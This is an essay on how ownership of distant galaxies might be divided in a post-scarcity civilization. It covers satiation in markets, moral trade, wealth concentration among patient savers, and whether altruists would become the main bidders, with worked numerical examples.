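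This is a problem for the ordinary theory of markets. In a variation of the thousand-person market, each of the 990 wants only half a near unit and nothing distant, while the ten want only distant resources, and as much of them as possible. The 990 use 495 of the 1,000 near units. Nobody wants the rest, so the price of near resources falls to zero. The ten then have nothing to trade except the distant units they already own, and the other 990 distant units remain unsold. But if the price of distant units also fell to zero, the ten would demand an unlimited amount, so no set of prices balances supply and demand.

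*Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices* (Drèze and Aumann, 1986) describes how, whatever the prices, some traders may have all they want before they have spent their whole budget, and how the unspent money can prevent any equilibrium. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people always want more of something, or at least that trade could never bring them enough to reach satiation. *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences* (Mas-Colell, 1992) treats satiation as occasional. It can arise, for example, when people choose their chances of getting an indivisible object such as a house, since nobody can use more than a 100% chance. In a civilization with a large surplus, satiation would be the normal case.

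An equilibrium can exist again if some people may spend more than their property is worth, as *Indivisible goods and fiat money* explains. Economists call this extra allowance a dividend, and Drèze and Müller introduced it in 1980 for markets with fixed prices. In the example, a dividend worth 99 distant units for each person is enough. The 990 ignore theirs, and each of the ten uses it to take 100 distant units, so all the distant resources go to people who want them.

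The former owners receive nothing they value, however, so this solution is more a giveaway than a sale. Someone would have to set up and enforce the allowance. If most people were truly satiated, prices would have little effect on how their galaxies were used. That would depend on whether the owners gave them away, abandoned them, left them to heirs or voted on them.

Few people are likely to be satisfied in every respect, though, and several things might still tempt them to trade, including location. Religious people care about particular places on Earth, such as Mecca or the Ganges, and would not accept a copy in another galaxy. A buyer who owned land near such a place, or had a say over its future, could offer them something that would stay scarce however rich everyone became.

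Location may also make people who care about rank willing to sell their stars. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that they would compete over the price of their property instead of its size, just as nobody today shows off wealth by the total weight of their possessions. If distant stars are cheap and land near Earth is expensive, someone who wants to impress her neighbours should sell her stars and buy land.

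People who will want for nothing in a thousand years still want many things now, so a buyer could also pay them today for a claim on galaxies that no one can yet reach. On Kwa's figures, each person's equal share, two and a half galaxies, would sell for between $625 and $62,500. Even $625 would be useful to much of the world's population, and many holders of land warrants and privatization vouchers have sold comparable claims for quick cash. But people can make such a sale only if they already have a recognized claim to their share, and nobody has one now.

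Buyers could also offer safety. A person with all the comfort she wants may still fear accidents, or a neighbour who owns a million galaxies. Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that with suitable technology, one party's resources need not threaten another's security, even when their holdings are very unequal. If so, buyers could offer defences and binding promises as part of the exchange. They might give up little by doing so, since they have little use for the region around Earth.

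### Moral trade

A person who has no further use for resources may still care how other people behave. This makes moral trade possible, an exchange that each side accepts because it makes the world better by that side's moral view. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) uses the term slightly more broadly, for any trade that differences in moral views make possible, including trades where one side just takes money.

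In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares above all about animal suffering, and her friend Paul cares about global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty as long as Paul eats no meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they care little about, and each thinks the world is better off overall.

Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the two donations would cancel out, both people should prefer to give the $2,000 to a poverty charity they both support. The trade can still work if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then count the two original donations together as a $500 gain for their side, and should still switch as long as a dollar for the poverty charity does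 more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own side's campaign.

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) put a similar offer to 2,244 Americans. Participants imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and could redirect it to a charity such as a children's hospital if an opponent did the same. The share who accepted was 86.2% when the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties and 73% when they were pro-choice and pro-life organizations. No real money was at stake, and people with stronger views, who are the most likely to donate, were less willing to accept. Still, the results suggest that most people have no basic objection to such deals.

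The most common specific worry was that the other person would not keep the bargain. Pelc's model shows why this is reasonable. Let γ be the value a person places on each dollar of advantage for their own side, and α the value they place on each dollar for the shared charity. If both keep the deal, each gets 200α. Someone who secretly sends their $100 to their own party while the opponent keeps the deal gets

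100γ + 100α.

Cheating therefore pays whenever γ is larger than α, that is, for anyone who cares more about the political cause than about the charity.

Ord calls this problem factual trust and separates it from a harder one, counterfactual trust, in which Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could find promising deals at very low cost and make unbreakable contracts possible, which would prevent cheating. But a contract cannot show what someone would have done without it. A person who would have left her galaxies idle could claim to have plans for them that a buyer would hate, and ask for payment to drop those plans, which at worst becomes extortion.

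Moral trades between rich and poor countries already exist. In 1987 the environmental group Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 such swaps since then. Bolivia kept its land and gave up only certain uses of it. An owner of galaxies could likewise keep her title and let someone else decide what to build there.

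Moral concessions may work even better than money for sellers who already have enough. Tomasik notes in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that offering people money for something they hold sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, while offering to give way on another sacred matter makes them more willing. Someone who would be insulted by an offer of money for her share of space might give it up in return for a promise that nobody will ever create suffering minds there. A buyer who had no plans to create such minds would lose little by agreeing.

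### When both sides want more of everything

These exchanges work because the parties value different things, or because one of them is satisfied with little. Tomasik compares the second case to insurance. Someone who wants only one immortal copy of herself, and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning control of the whole accessible universe, should gladly trade that chance for one guaranteed star. The other party gets nearly everything in exchange for giving up that star.

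Two linear claimants may have nothing to gain from a deal. In Tomasik's example, one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples as possible. If the first is twice as powerful, they might agree to divide all resources two to one. But each would be just as happy to fight for everything at two-to-one odds, as long as the fight used up no resources. After the division, one side loses exactly as much from any transfer as the other gains.

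Groups can still trade if they need different materials. Tomasik imagines a contest between paperclip makers, who need planets rich in iron and carbon, and a group that simulates flourishing lives and needs the energy of stars. Each group could trade away the resources it needs less. The gains from trade would shrink if advanced technology could easily turn any kind of matter or energy into any other.

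The larger hope lies in hybrid goods, which serve two values at once with the same resources. Forethought's example is a society whose members are both very happy and very wise, which could satisfy people who care only about happiness as well as people who care mainly about wisdom. Suppose that one group owns two-thirds of the galaxies and another owns one-third, and that a hybrid galaxy is 60% as good for each group as a galaxy devoted entirely to its own ideal. They turn 70% of all the galaxies into hybrids, and the larger group uses the other 30% for itself. On a scale where having every galaxy is worth 100, the larger group gets

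0.6 × 70 + 30 = 72

instead of 67, and the smaller group gets

0.6 × 70 = 42

instead of 33.

For two groups, this works only if each considers the hybrid more than half as good as its own ideal. Tomasik describes a case that might meet this condition. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. If the two are equally strong and fight for total control, each expects half of what it wants. But they might agree to keep the large animals and the variety of species, remove most of the insects, and replace some creatures with robots that do not suffer. If each side considered the result 60% as good as its ideal, both would prefer it to a fight.

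Forethought doubts that linear values would often allow hybrids this good. With enough technology, each side could pursue the arrangement of matter it considers best, and the two arrangements may have almost nothing in common. Similar views can be the hardest to combine. Two people who each want the universe filled with worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Pelc finds the same pattern in politics, where people have less to trade once all their disagreements line up along a single divide.

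Some agents might not want to share at all. Tomasik considers one who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. With all the matter M in the accessible universe, this agent could create value M². Half the matter would yield only M²/4, while an even chance of getting it all is worth M²/2 on average. Two such agents would both rather toss a coin for all the matter than divide it.

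Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Ordinary linear claimants without a good hybrid would buy galaxies from everyone else roughly in proportion to what each could pay, and the galaxies would stay divided that way because no later trade would make both sides much better off.

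## Do patient savers end up owning the surplus?

Ownership of distant resources could also become concentrated without anyone selling a claim to them. If some people spend a smaller part of their wealth each year than others and invest the rest, their share of total wealth grows. By the time probes leave for other galaxies, these savers may own most of the economy that builds the probes.

### Two savers

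Suppose two people earn the same return r on their investments. At the start of each year, one spends 2% of her wealth and the other spends 3% of his. Someone who spends a fraction s of their wealth has (1 + r)(1 − s) times as much a year later. When one fortune is divided by the other, the return cancels out, so after t years the ratio between them has grown by a factor of

(0.98 ÷ 0.97)^t.

The patient saver therefore gains about 1% a year on the other, whether the economy is booming or stagnant.

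| Years | Patient share, starting from one-half | Patient share, starting from one-thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 99.4% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 97% |

A patient minority that starts with a thousandth of all wealth owns half of it after about 670 years. Even one patient person who starts with average wealth, in a world of eight billion where everyone else spends 3%, would own half of all wealth after about 2,200 years. That is short compared with the million years humanity could wait, with little loss, before dividing the galaxies.

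If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, spending habits like these follow from pure time preference. A person who weights next year's satisfaction at 98% of this year's does best to spend 2% of her wealth each year.

The less patient saver does not have to become poor. At a 5% return, his fortune grows by 1.85% a year. If that growth could continue for a thousand years, he would be 90 million times richer than when he started but would own less than 0.01% of the total.

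### Ramsey's conjecture

The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that a society whose members differed in patience would split into a thrifty class with all it could want and an improvident class living at subsistence. Takashi Hayashi describes how the standard economic model of saving leads to this split. If the interest rate never changes, some households run their wealth down towards zero or subsistence, while the wealth of the others grows without limit.

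Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) proves Ramsey's suggestion for an economy where the interest rate falls as capital accumulates. Suppose one household discounts the future by 2% a year and another by 3%. While capital is scarce and earns 5%, both save, and their saving lowers the return. When the return reaches 3%, the less patient household has no reason to save more. The more patient one keeps saving, which pushes the return down towards 2%. The less patient household would now rather spend its savings than earn so little on them, so it eventually spends them all and lives on its wages. In the long run the most patient household owns all the capital, however small its advantage in patience.

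New arrivals can change this result. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) studies an economy where new people keep arriving with no wealth and existing members do not plan for them. In some cases the most patient still end up with everything, but in others less patient people hold capital too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can each move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

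Patience is also not the only reason people save. If ρ is a person's rate of time preference and η measures how fast their wants fade, the standard model has their spending grow each year by about

(r − ρ) / η.

Suppose two people both discount the future at 1% a year and earn 5% on their savings. If one has logarithmic wants (η = 1), her spending and wealth grow by 4% a year. If the other's wants fade faster, at η = 1.5, his spending and wealth grow by 2.7%. So while the economy is growing, even among equally patient people, those whose wants fade more slowly come to own a larger share of the wealth. Someone with a linear want would save everything as long as the return was higher than their discount rate, and would begin to spend only when growth slowed.

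The same arithmetic can favour people who want very little. A contented person with a billion dollars who spends $100,000 a year spends 0.01% of her wealth annually. If she leaves the rest invested, her wealth grows about 2% a year faster than that of the patient saver in the first example. Becker's model does not include such a person, because its households always want to consume more. Low spending makes a fortune grow faster whatever the reason for it, so some of the largest fortunes might end up with owners who have no plans for them. Their heirs or managers would then decide how to use the money.

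### Risk and survival

Real investments are uncertain, and the people who earn the highest average returns do not always stay in business. Suppose a venture each year either triples the money put into it or loses it all, with equal probability. On average, each dollar becomes $1.50. A risk-neutral investor, who cares only about the average outcome, puts in everything every year. After 20 years, her average wealth is about 3,300 times what she began with (1.5²⁰). But she has any money at all only if she has won 20 times in a row, which has about a one in a million chance of happening.

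A more cautious investor might follow the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. It maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth, or equivalently the expected logarithm of wealth. Here that means risking a quarter of her wealth each year. With ten wins and ten losses she ends up with 3.2 times her original wealth, and the average over all outcomes is 10.5 times. If the two investors start with equal wealth, the reckless one has 99.7% of their combined expected wealth, even though she is almost certain to finish with nothing.

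People with linear wants have reason to gamble like this, which threatens the argument that they will end up with the surplus. In most possible futures, the survivors would be people who invested as if their wants were logarithmic.

But if linear claimants bet separately, the group can prosper even as most of its members are ruined. If 80 million of them each took the gamble above independently, about 76 would still have money after 20 years, and together they would own some 3,300 times what the whole group started with. The group would be ruined only if everyone bet on the same events. The size of the universe also limits the gamble. Someone who began with two and a half galaxies and won 20 times running would have 8.7 billion, and one more win would bring that to 26 billion, more than the accessible universe contains. Once people are betting shares of a fixed stock, one person can gain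 only what others lose, and fair bets no longer raise anyone's expected holdings.

In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley summarize research, including their own from 1992, on this kind of selection in markets where investors' trades set the prices. An investor who saves at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else, and divides those savings among assets in proportion to their true probabilities of paying off, eventually owns everything unless someone else follows an equally good rule. Other investors can choose rationally, given their own tastes, and still lose all their money to this one.

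The result changes when investors plan their saving as well as their bets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, only patience and accurate beliefs determine who survives, regardless of attitudes to risk. The theorem assumes that the economy's total resources have an upper limit, that everyone values each additional unit of consumption less as they get more, and that people would go to any length to avoid having nothing. A person with strictly linear wants, who values every unit equally, fits neither of the last two assumptions, so the theorem does not show that such a person would avoid ruin.

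Accurate beliefs can matter more than patience. In the simplest version of the theory, the investor with the highest value of

ln β − D

survives, where β is the weight given to next year relative to this year and D measures the error in the investor's beliefs. Suppose the economy's fortunes each year depend on a fair coin, but the patient saver (β = 0.98) thinks heads has a 60% chance. Her error is

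D = ½ ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + ½ ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.020,

which gives her a score of −0.041. The less patient saver (β = 0.97) has correct beliefs and scores −0.030, so he ends up with everything. Over time she bets too much on sequences with too many heads, and sells him claims on the ones that actually happen. A group with no pure time preference but wrong ideas about the distant future could lose its wealth in the same way.

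In incomplete markets, where people cannot trade claims on every event, selection can even favour investors with mistaken beliefs. Blume and Easley describe how over-optimistic buyers may drive the price of an asset so high that sensible investors decide to spend more now and save less. That is the right choice for them, but they eventually lose their place in the market. Markets for claims on the distant future are about as incomplete as markets can be, since nobody today can insure against a revolution 500 years from now.

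### Patience for what?

In 2013, Paul Christiano extended the idea from investors to values in general. He argued that anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they want them for, which counts against the common assumption that natural selection favours selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves would both start by acquiring resources or stopping the other from expanding.

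Christiano gave two reasons why the people who care most about the long run have not already become the most influential. Animals do not plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution gave them immediate drives to eat and reproduce. People also pass on their values very imperfectly. Children form their own, and a foundation must hire staff whose views gradually pull it back towards those of the general population. If people could choose their successors' values directly, as they might with machine intelligence, those who cared most about the long run would shape each new generation more than others did. They would save more, might have more children, and would use political influence to affect distant outcomes. Christiano concluded that people who care today about what happens in a thousand years will have the most influence then.

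The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar prediction in *Long Views Are Coming*, but puts more weight on the ability to plan. Farmers had to learn to save grain and seed for the following year, and modern organizations can carry out modest plans over a few years. Hanson expects competition to keep selecting for longer plans until the dominant actors take a long view. One obstacle is that people who make very long plans rarely answer for the results. A failed five-year plan can wreck a career, but someone with a fifty-year plan can earn a good living from it and retire before it fails. To hold planners to account, Hanson suggests testing prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Longer lives might not help, since people could still prefer short-term gains even if they lived forever.

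If people cannot learn to take a long view, Hanson would consider letting organizations compete without close human control, so that the ones that plan best survive. He admits he is somewhat uneasy about creating powerful organizations whose goals differ from those of the people alive at the time. Nothing in this process would ensure that the surviving organizations had good goals.

Forethought makes the same criticism of the hope that patience will bring altruists to power. Altruists may save more because they hope to help more people later, but a person can be just as patient about their own future pleasure or about spreading a mistaken ideology. Christiano was more hopeful because people's views about the distant future tend to resemble their stated moral views. Christiano expected a fair bargain among those views to fall short of Christiano's own ideal by perhaps a factor of ten, but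 probably not a thousand. That is a judgment about which people are patient, which the theory of saving cannot settle.

Forethought also points out that the most important decisions may come too soon for compounding to matter. A minority that began with 0.1% of all wealth, and whose wealth grew 1% a year faster than everyone else's, would have only 0.14% after 30 years. In the thousand-person market, by contrast, eager buyers who began with 1% of the distant resources acquired about 90% in a single round of trading. If people divide the galaxies this century, trade will probably affect who owns them much more than patience will.

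### When machines replace labour

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that AI could remove the main economic force that has limited wealth inequality. More hammers are of little use without more workers to use them, so when the rich accumulate capital, returns fall and wages rise. The essay cites a review of 77 studies that found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. Thomas Piketty's warning that inequality tends to grow without limit was therefore probably wrong about the past. But if machines can do all the work, including building more machines, returns need not fall as capital accumulates, and nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital.

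Inequality would still level off if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same share of income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income would then be around 0.95, on a scale from 0 for complete equality to 1 when one person receives everything. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality would keep growing instead of levelling off only if the people at the top persistently saved more or earned higher returns, and neither taxes nor upheavals interrupted them.

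According to the essay, large investors will probably keep some advantage in returns, because many of the fastest-growing companies are private and closed to small savers. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. This advantage can offset a poorer saver's greater patience. For example, the wealth of a rich person who earns 6% and spends 3% a year grows at almost the same rate as that of a poorer person who earns 5% and spends 2%.

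Patience is only one of four things that Trammell and Patel say would determine who inherits the earth. The others are starting out rich, taking risks in roughly the way the Kelly rule recommends, and making sure that one's heirs do the same. Trusts that forbid heirs to spend the capital already help with the last, and AI systems might make such commitments easier to keep. In a note introducing their essay, Patel predicts that descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors will control all the galaxies.

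The economist Brian Albrecht objects, in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), that capital can outgrow everything else only if its return stays high enough forever to cover depreciation and the reward savers require for waiting, however much capital already exists. Fast progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, each new machine must earn more than 33% of its cost a year. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops. Owners of capital might then receive 70 or 80% of all income, and workers the rest.

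This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share of income will fall to zero, but a weaker reason to expect ownership to remain widespread. In the economy Becker described, accumulation also stops because returns have fallen to what savers require, and the most patient household ends up with all the capital. Workers would still earn wages but would have no savings with which to claim a galaxy.

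Governments could stop the process through taxes. In the example of the two savers, an extra wealth tax of about 1% a year on the more patient one would keep their shares constant. Trammell and Patel recommend steep, progressive taxes on capital, which they think could become easier to justify once high pay is no longer needed to get people to work. But the taxes would be hard to collect, because owners could move new investment to countries with lower taxes or into outer space. Albrecht adds that as long as the economy still needs workers, taxing capital would discourage saving and lower wages. If governments did cap inequality permanently, Trammell and Patel think the families with the most children might come to own the largest share.

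### Whether old wealth keeps its share

All these calculations assume that investments made today will remain valuable claims on the future economy. Much of each year's growth now comes from new companies that take business from older ones. Founders and early employees own a large part of these new companies, which gives newcomers a chance to overtake established fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect that chance to disappear once the entrepreneurs are machines that people can own and bequeath.

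One reader of the essay drew the opposite conclusion. Rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, and outsiders cannot simply buy a share of everything, because insiders know much more about what is valuable. The reader expected AI systems to have that advantage and end up with almost all capital. Even if people kept legal control of their AI systems, passive owners of old portfolios might lose ground to anyone who understood the new assets better.

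Political upheaval is a more direct danger. Suppose each century brings a 10% chance of a revolution or conquest that cancels old claims. The minority that started with a thousandth of all wealth needs about 670 years to own half, and has only about an even chance of getting that far without such an event. After each one, compounding starts again from whatever division the victors impose. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI might make the world stable enough to prevent such events. If so, the wealth people hold when that stability begins will matter a great deal, and anyone who gained power in the last upheaval will have a head start over those who only saved.

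## Would altruists be the main bidders?

How galaxies are used depends on what their eventual owners want, whether ownership shifts through sales or saving. The hopeful view is that most of these owners will be altruists, because selfish wants run out first. This could happen within one person, whose selfish wants are met before their altruistic ones, or across a population, where selfish people stop wanting more before altruists do. The evidence for both is mixed.

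### Why a weak wish to do good might win

Most people want some things for themselves and some things for others. Take again the woman with a logarithmic want for comfort, of strength k, and a weak linear want, of strength a, for happy lives elsewhere. She never spends more than k/a stars on comfort. If k/a is a million, her generosity depends almost entirely on how rich she is:

| Stars she owns | Share she spends on others |
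|---|---|
| 1 million | 0% |
| 2 million | 50% |
| 10 million | 90% |
| 1 billion | 99.9% |

If she is very wealthy, the strength of her altruism hardly affects the fraction of her wealth she spends on others. If she cared a thousand times less about them, so that k/a was a billion, she would still spend 99.6% of an equal share of the accessible universe on them. She would spend nothing on them only if k/a were more than 250 billion, the number of stars in that share.

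The result depends on her altruism being linear, or at least fading more slowly than her desire for comfort. Forethought gives two reasons to expect this. First, many people think the value of creating a happy life here does not depend on how many happy lives there are in remote galaxies or were in the distant past. Given some standard technical assumptions, that view implies that value rises in direct proportion to the number of equally happy lives. Second, altruism can be nearly linear even for someone who thinks goodness has diminishing returns. If the universe beyond our reach already contains a thousand times as much good as we could ever add, and total value is the logarithm of total good, then the last bit of good we add is worth only 0.1% less than the first.

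Hardly anyone today has plans for distant galaxies, and Forethought notes that the few people with values on that scale are unusually likely to be altruists. If that stayed true, altruists would face few rival bidders when everyone else sold.

### What the rich give away now

Billionaires are the closest thing today to people who have run out of things to buy, and they give away little. Forethought put their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) puts their current wealth at $15.1 trillion, which would make the share 6.6%. Fortune (2025) reports that billionaires gave or pledged about $185 billion over the past decade, or 3.25% of their wealth. Ten years of 5% returns would equal half their wealth, so they gave or pledged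 about 6.5% of their returns. The true share is somewhat higher because their fortunes were smaller ten years ago.

Billionaires' giving doesn't rise with wealth as steeply as it would if their wants were like the woman's. On Gioino's figures, the average billionaire has about $3.8 billion, could earn $190 million a year from it, and gives about $12.5 million. If the rest of that income were all a billionaire wanted for comfort, someone ten times as rich would give away 90% of their income. In a Forbes analysis carried by Graphic Online, 74% of the 400 richest Americans had given away less than 5% of their wealth, and only eleven had given 20% or more. Only 19 of the 50 biggest donors of 2025 were on the Forbes list of the 400 richest, according to Fortune (2026).

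Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, is an extreme case. IBTimes UK's *World's Richest Man, Least Generous* reports a Forbes estimate that Musk has given about $500 million directly to people in need, or 0.06% of his wealth. He has also moved $8.5 billion of Tesla stock, about 1% of his wealth, into his own foundations. Musk regards his companies as philanthropy. If building rockets counts as philanthropy, altruism is hard to separate from other large ambitions.

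Promises to give later have a mixed record. The Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010, asks billionaires to give away at least half of their fortunes during their lives or in their wills. Only nine of its 256 signers have done so, but most are still alive, so the record of those who have died is a fairer test. Fortune (2025) reports that eight of the 22 American signers who had died met the pledge before death. The wealth of the original American signers has grown by 166% after inflation.

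These figures do not prove that the rich are selfish, because billionaires reinvest most of the money they keep, and some of it reaches charity later. The estate of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave $3.1 billion seven years after his death (Fortune, *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025*, 2026). Americans left $62 billion to charity in their wills in 2025, up 17% according to Fore (*Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard’*, 2026). Living donors are giving more too. The ultra-wealthy in the United States gave $107 billion in 2025, 43% more than in 2022 (Randall, *US ultra wealthy gave $107bn in 2025 as philanthropy reshapes wealth planning*, 2026). But tax relief pays for part of this giving. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of each dollar an ultra-wealthy American donates.

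Some people who write about the long-term future expect no shift towards altruism. They argue that most people are selfish and will stay so, and that those who control powerful AI will use it mainly to increase their own consumption. People today are far richer than their ancestors, yet it is not obvious that they give away a larger fraction of their income. The usual reply is that nobody has yet been rich enough to run out of selfish uses for money. That may be true, but advanced technology will also create new selfish uses, and some of them, such as making copies of oneself, may keep benefiting people in proportion to the resources spent.

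### Caring about others without caring how many

Even generous people may have little use for a galaxy. Many donors today want to help people who are poor or sick. In a civilization with a large surplus, everyone has as much as they want for ordinary living, so a donor who cares only about poverty and sickness has nothing to fund. The bidders for distant space would be scope-sensitive altruists, people who want to benefit others and care in proportion to how many they benefit.

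Such people seem to be rare. In an American survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If these answers are taken literally, saving a hundred times as many birds was worth only 10% more. Donors behave similarly. Forethought points out that when people learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought, they very rarely give a larger share of their income.

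The effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar, gives a rough idea of how much money scope-sensitive people direct. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in the movement, William MacAskill estimated that donors gave about $1.8 billion to highly effective charities in the latest year. That was 40 to 50% more than the year before, but only 0.3% of what Americans alone give to charity.

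The survey answers may reflect the limits of people's imagination more than their values. People probably picture the same single bird covered in oil whether there are 2,000 or 200,000. Someone who thought about it for longer, or with better advice, might decide that each bird matters equally.

Careful reflection can also lead people away from linear altruism. On MacAskill's "saturation view", each additional life that copies or closely resembles existing ones adds less value than the one before, so total value approaches an upper limit. MacAskill dislikes the implication of most existing theories that the best future would repeat a single ideal life as many times as possible. Someone who holds the saturation view would want a great variety of lives and might value resources almost linearly up to a cosmic scale, but would eventually lose interest in more. MacAskill acknowledges that if bad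 experiences saturate too, the view has the unattractive implication that adding more people who suffer in a familiar way hardly makes the world worse.

### A hundred eager buyers instead of ten

Altruists also have to compete with everyone else whose wants fade slowly. Forethought's guess of 10 in N rests on how common linear wants are. If one person in N is an altruist, a fraction L of all people have linear wants, and every altruist is among them, the altruists' share of that group is

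(1/N) ÷ L.

If L is one in ten, the result is 10/N. The formula makes sense only when N is at least ten, since altruists cannot outnumber the group they belong to.

The result depends heavily on L, which nobody has measured. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists make up 10% of the linear claimants when L is 1%, but only 0.2% when L is one-half. Forethought expects L to rise because reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might lead many people to adopt linear values, and because great wealth would draw people towards whichever of their wants, selfish or not, faded most slowly.

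The thousand-person market shows what this competition does. In the original version, ten eager buyers ended up with about 90% of the distant resources. Suppose those ten are altruists, and that ninety collectors of galaxies and makers of copies are just as eager. Now 100 people spend 90% of their budgets on distant resources, and 900 spend 0.1%. The price p settles where

(900 × 0.001 + 100 × 0.9)(1 + p) = 1,000p

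p = 90.9 ÷ 909.1 ≈ 0.10.

Distant resources cost ten times as much as before, and each eager buyer ends up with about 9.9 units. The ten altruists together hold 99 of the 1,000 units, or 9.9%. By their own standards, each altruist is as well off as if they had received six times as much of both kinds of resource. In the original market, the figure was 46 times.

The contented majority again sells nearly everything, so trade still helps the altruists, raising their share of the distant resources from 1% to almost 10%. But trade cannot raise it above the fraction of the eager buyers' wealth that the altruists hold, because the other ninety eager buyers have no more reason to sell than they do.

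### Altruists who want different things

Even that 10% would not all go to one purpose. Two people can both be utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible and still disagree about what happiness is, which kinds of minds produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. MacAskill imagines two such utilitarians, each of whom thinks that the other's idea of happiness has no value, or perhaps a tenth as much as their own. Suppose the ten altruists in the market split into five equal camps like these. Each camp directs 2% of the distant resources. If it values what the other four do at a tenth of its own ideal, then by its standards altruists achieve

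2% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.8%

of what would be possible if it controlled everything.

More reflection might bring the camps together or drive them further apart. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* argues that present agreement is weak evidence of which will happen, because people have reflected so little on morality. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

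The outcome may depend on whether moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks. If it is, people with excellent advice might all discover the same moral truth. But that truth could be strange and demanding, and people might not act on it, just as many now accept the arguments for giving more to charity but do not give more. If there is no such truth, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same answer. MacAskill thinks large parts of humanity might converge, but he also takes seriously the possibility that eight billion people would end up with eight billion views.

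Some people with moral views about space would rather not fill it at all. The online essay *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* compares them to NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), residents who oppose new housing near their homes. These "cosmic NIMBYs" want a smaller future population because they think a less crowded universe would be better for the people already in it. Like existing residents, existing people can vote and organise, which the people who might otherwise come into existence cannot do.

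The essay cites the common reaction to the "repugnant conclusion" as a sign of this attitude. The repugnant conclusion is the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Most people reject it, perhaps partly because they imagine losing their own place in the happy world. But a larger population need not make anyone worse off. It might produce better art and faster science, and digital people could choose tastes that take few resources to satisfy.

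One reader of the essay replied that crowding cannot be the main reason to keep the universe empty. The Milky Way alone has enough stars to give everyone alive a solar system, and most other galaxies are too far away for much personal use. The reader thought aesthetic preferences would matter more, since some people may find an untouched universe more beautiful than one full of joyful lives. Others might feel uneasy about creating trillions of people much poorer than themselves.

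An altruist who wants the average person to be as happy as possible may have no use for distant galaxies and so will sell them, but one who wants wilderness can value each additional empty galaxy as much as the last. If two of the ten altruists in the market want wilderness, they buy 2% of the distant resources and leave them alone, and the other eight see that share as wasted.

### A million owners and one shared good

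Perhaps altruists do not need to win the bidding, because people who are almost entirely selfish might agree to devote resources to something good. In the simplest model of a moral public good, a million people each own one distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with copies of themselves or use it for something that everyone values a little, such as a civilization of flourishing people. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy devoted to the shared good, and does not care about anyone else's copies.

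Count a galaxy of one's own copies as worth 1. If all the owners act alone, they make copies, and each gets a value of 1. If they all devote their galaxies to the shared good instead, each gets

1,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1,000.

If all the owners give up what they want most and pool their resources, each does a thousand times better by their own standards. Pooling is better for them whenever the number of owners exceeds the ratio between the two values. With only 500 owners, pooling would give each a value of one-half, so they would do better to keep making copies.

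The economist Milton Friedman described a similar situation in 1962. Friedman was distressed by poverty and would benefit from its relief whoever paid for it, so people might be willing to contribute only if everyone else did too. Forethought applies this to a world of ten billion people with $100 trillion. A person who has x dollars of ordinary comforts and y dollars of copies, in a world that spends g dollars on the shared good, gets a total value of

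√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

| Who decides | Comforts | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | 0 |
| Ten billion equal owners, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
| Ten billion equal owners, acting together | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

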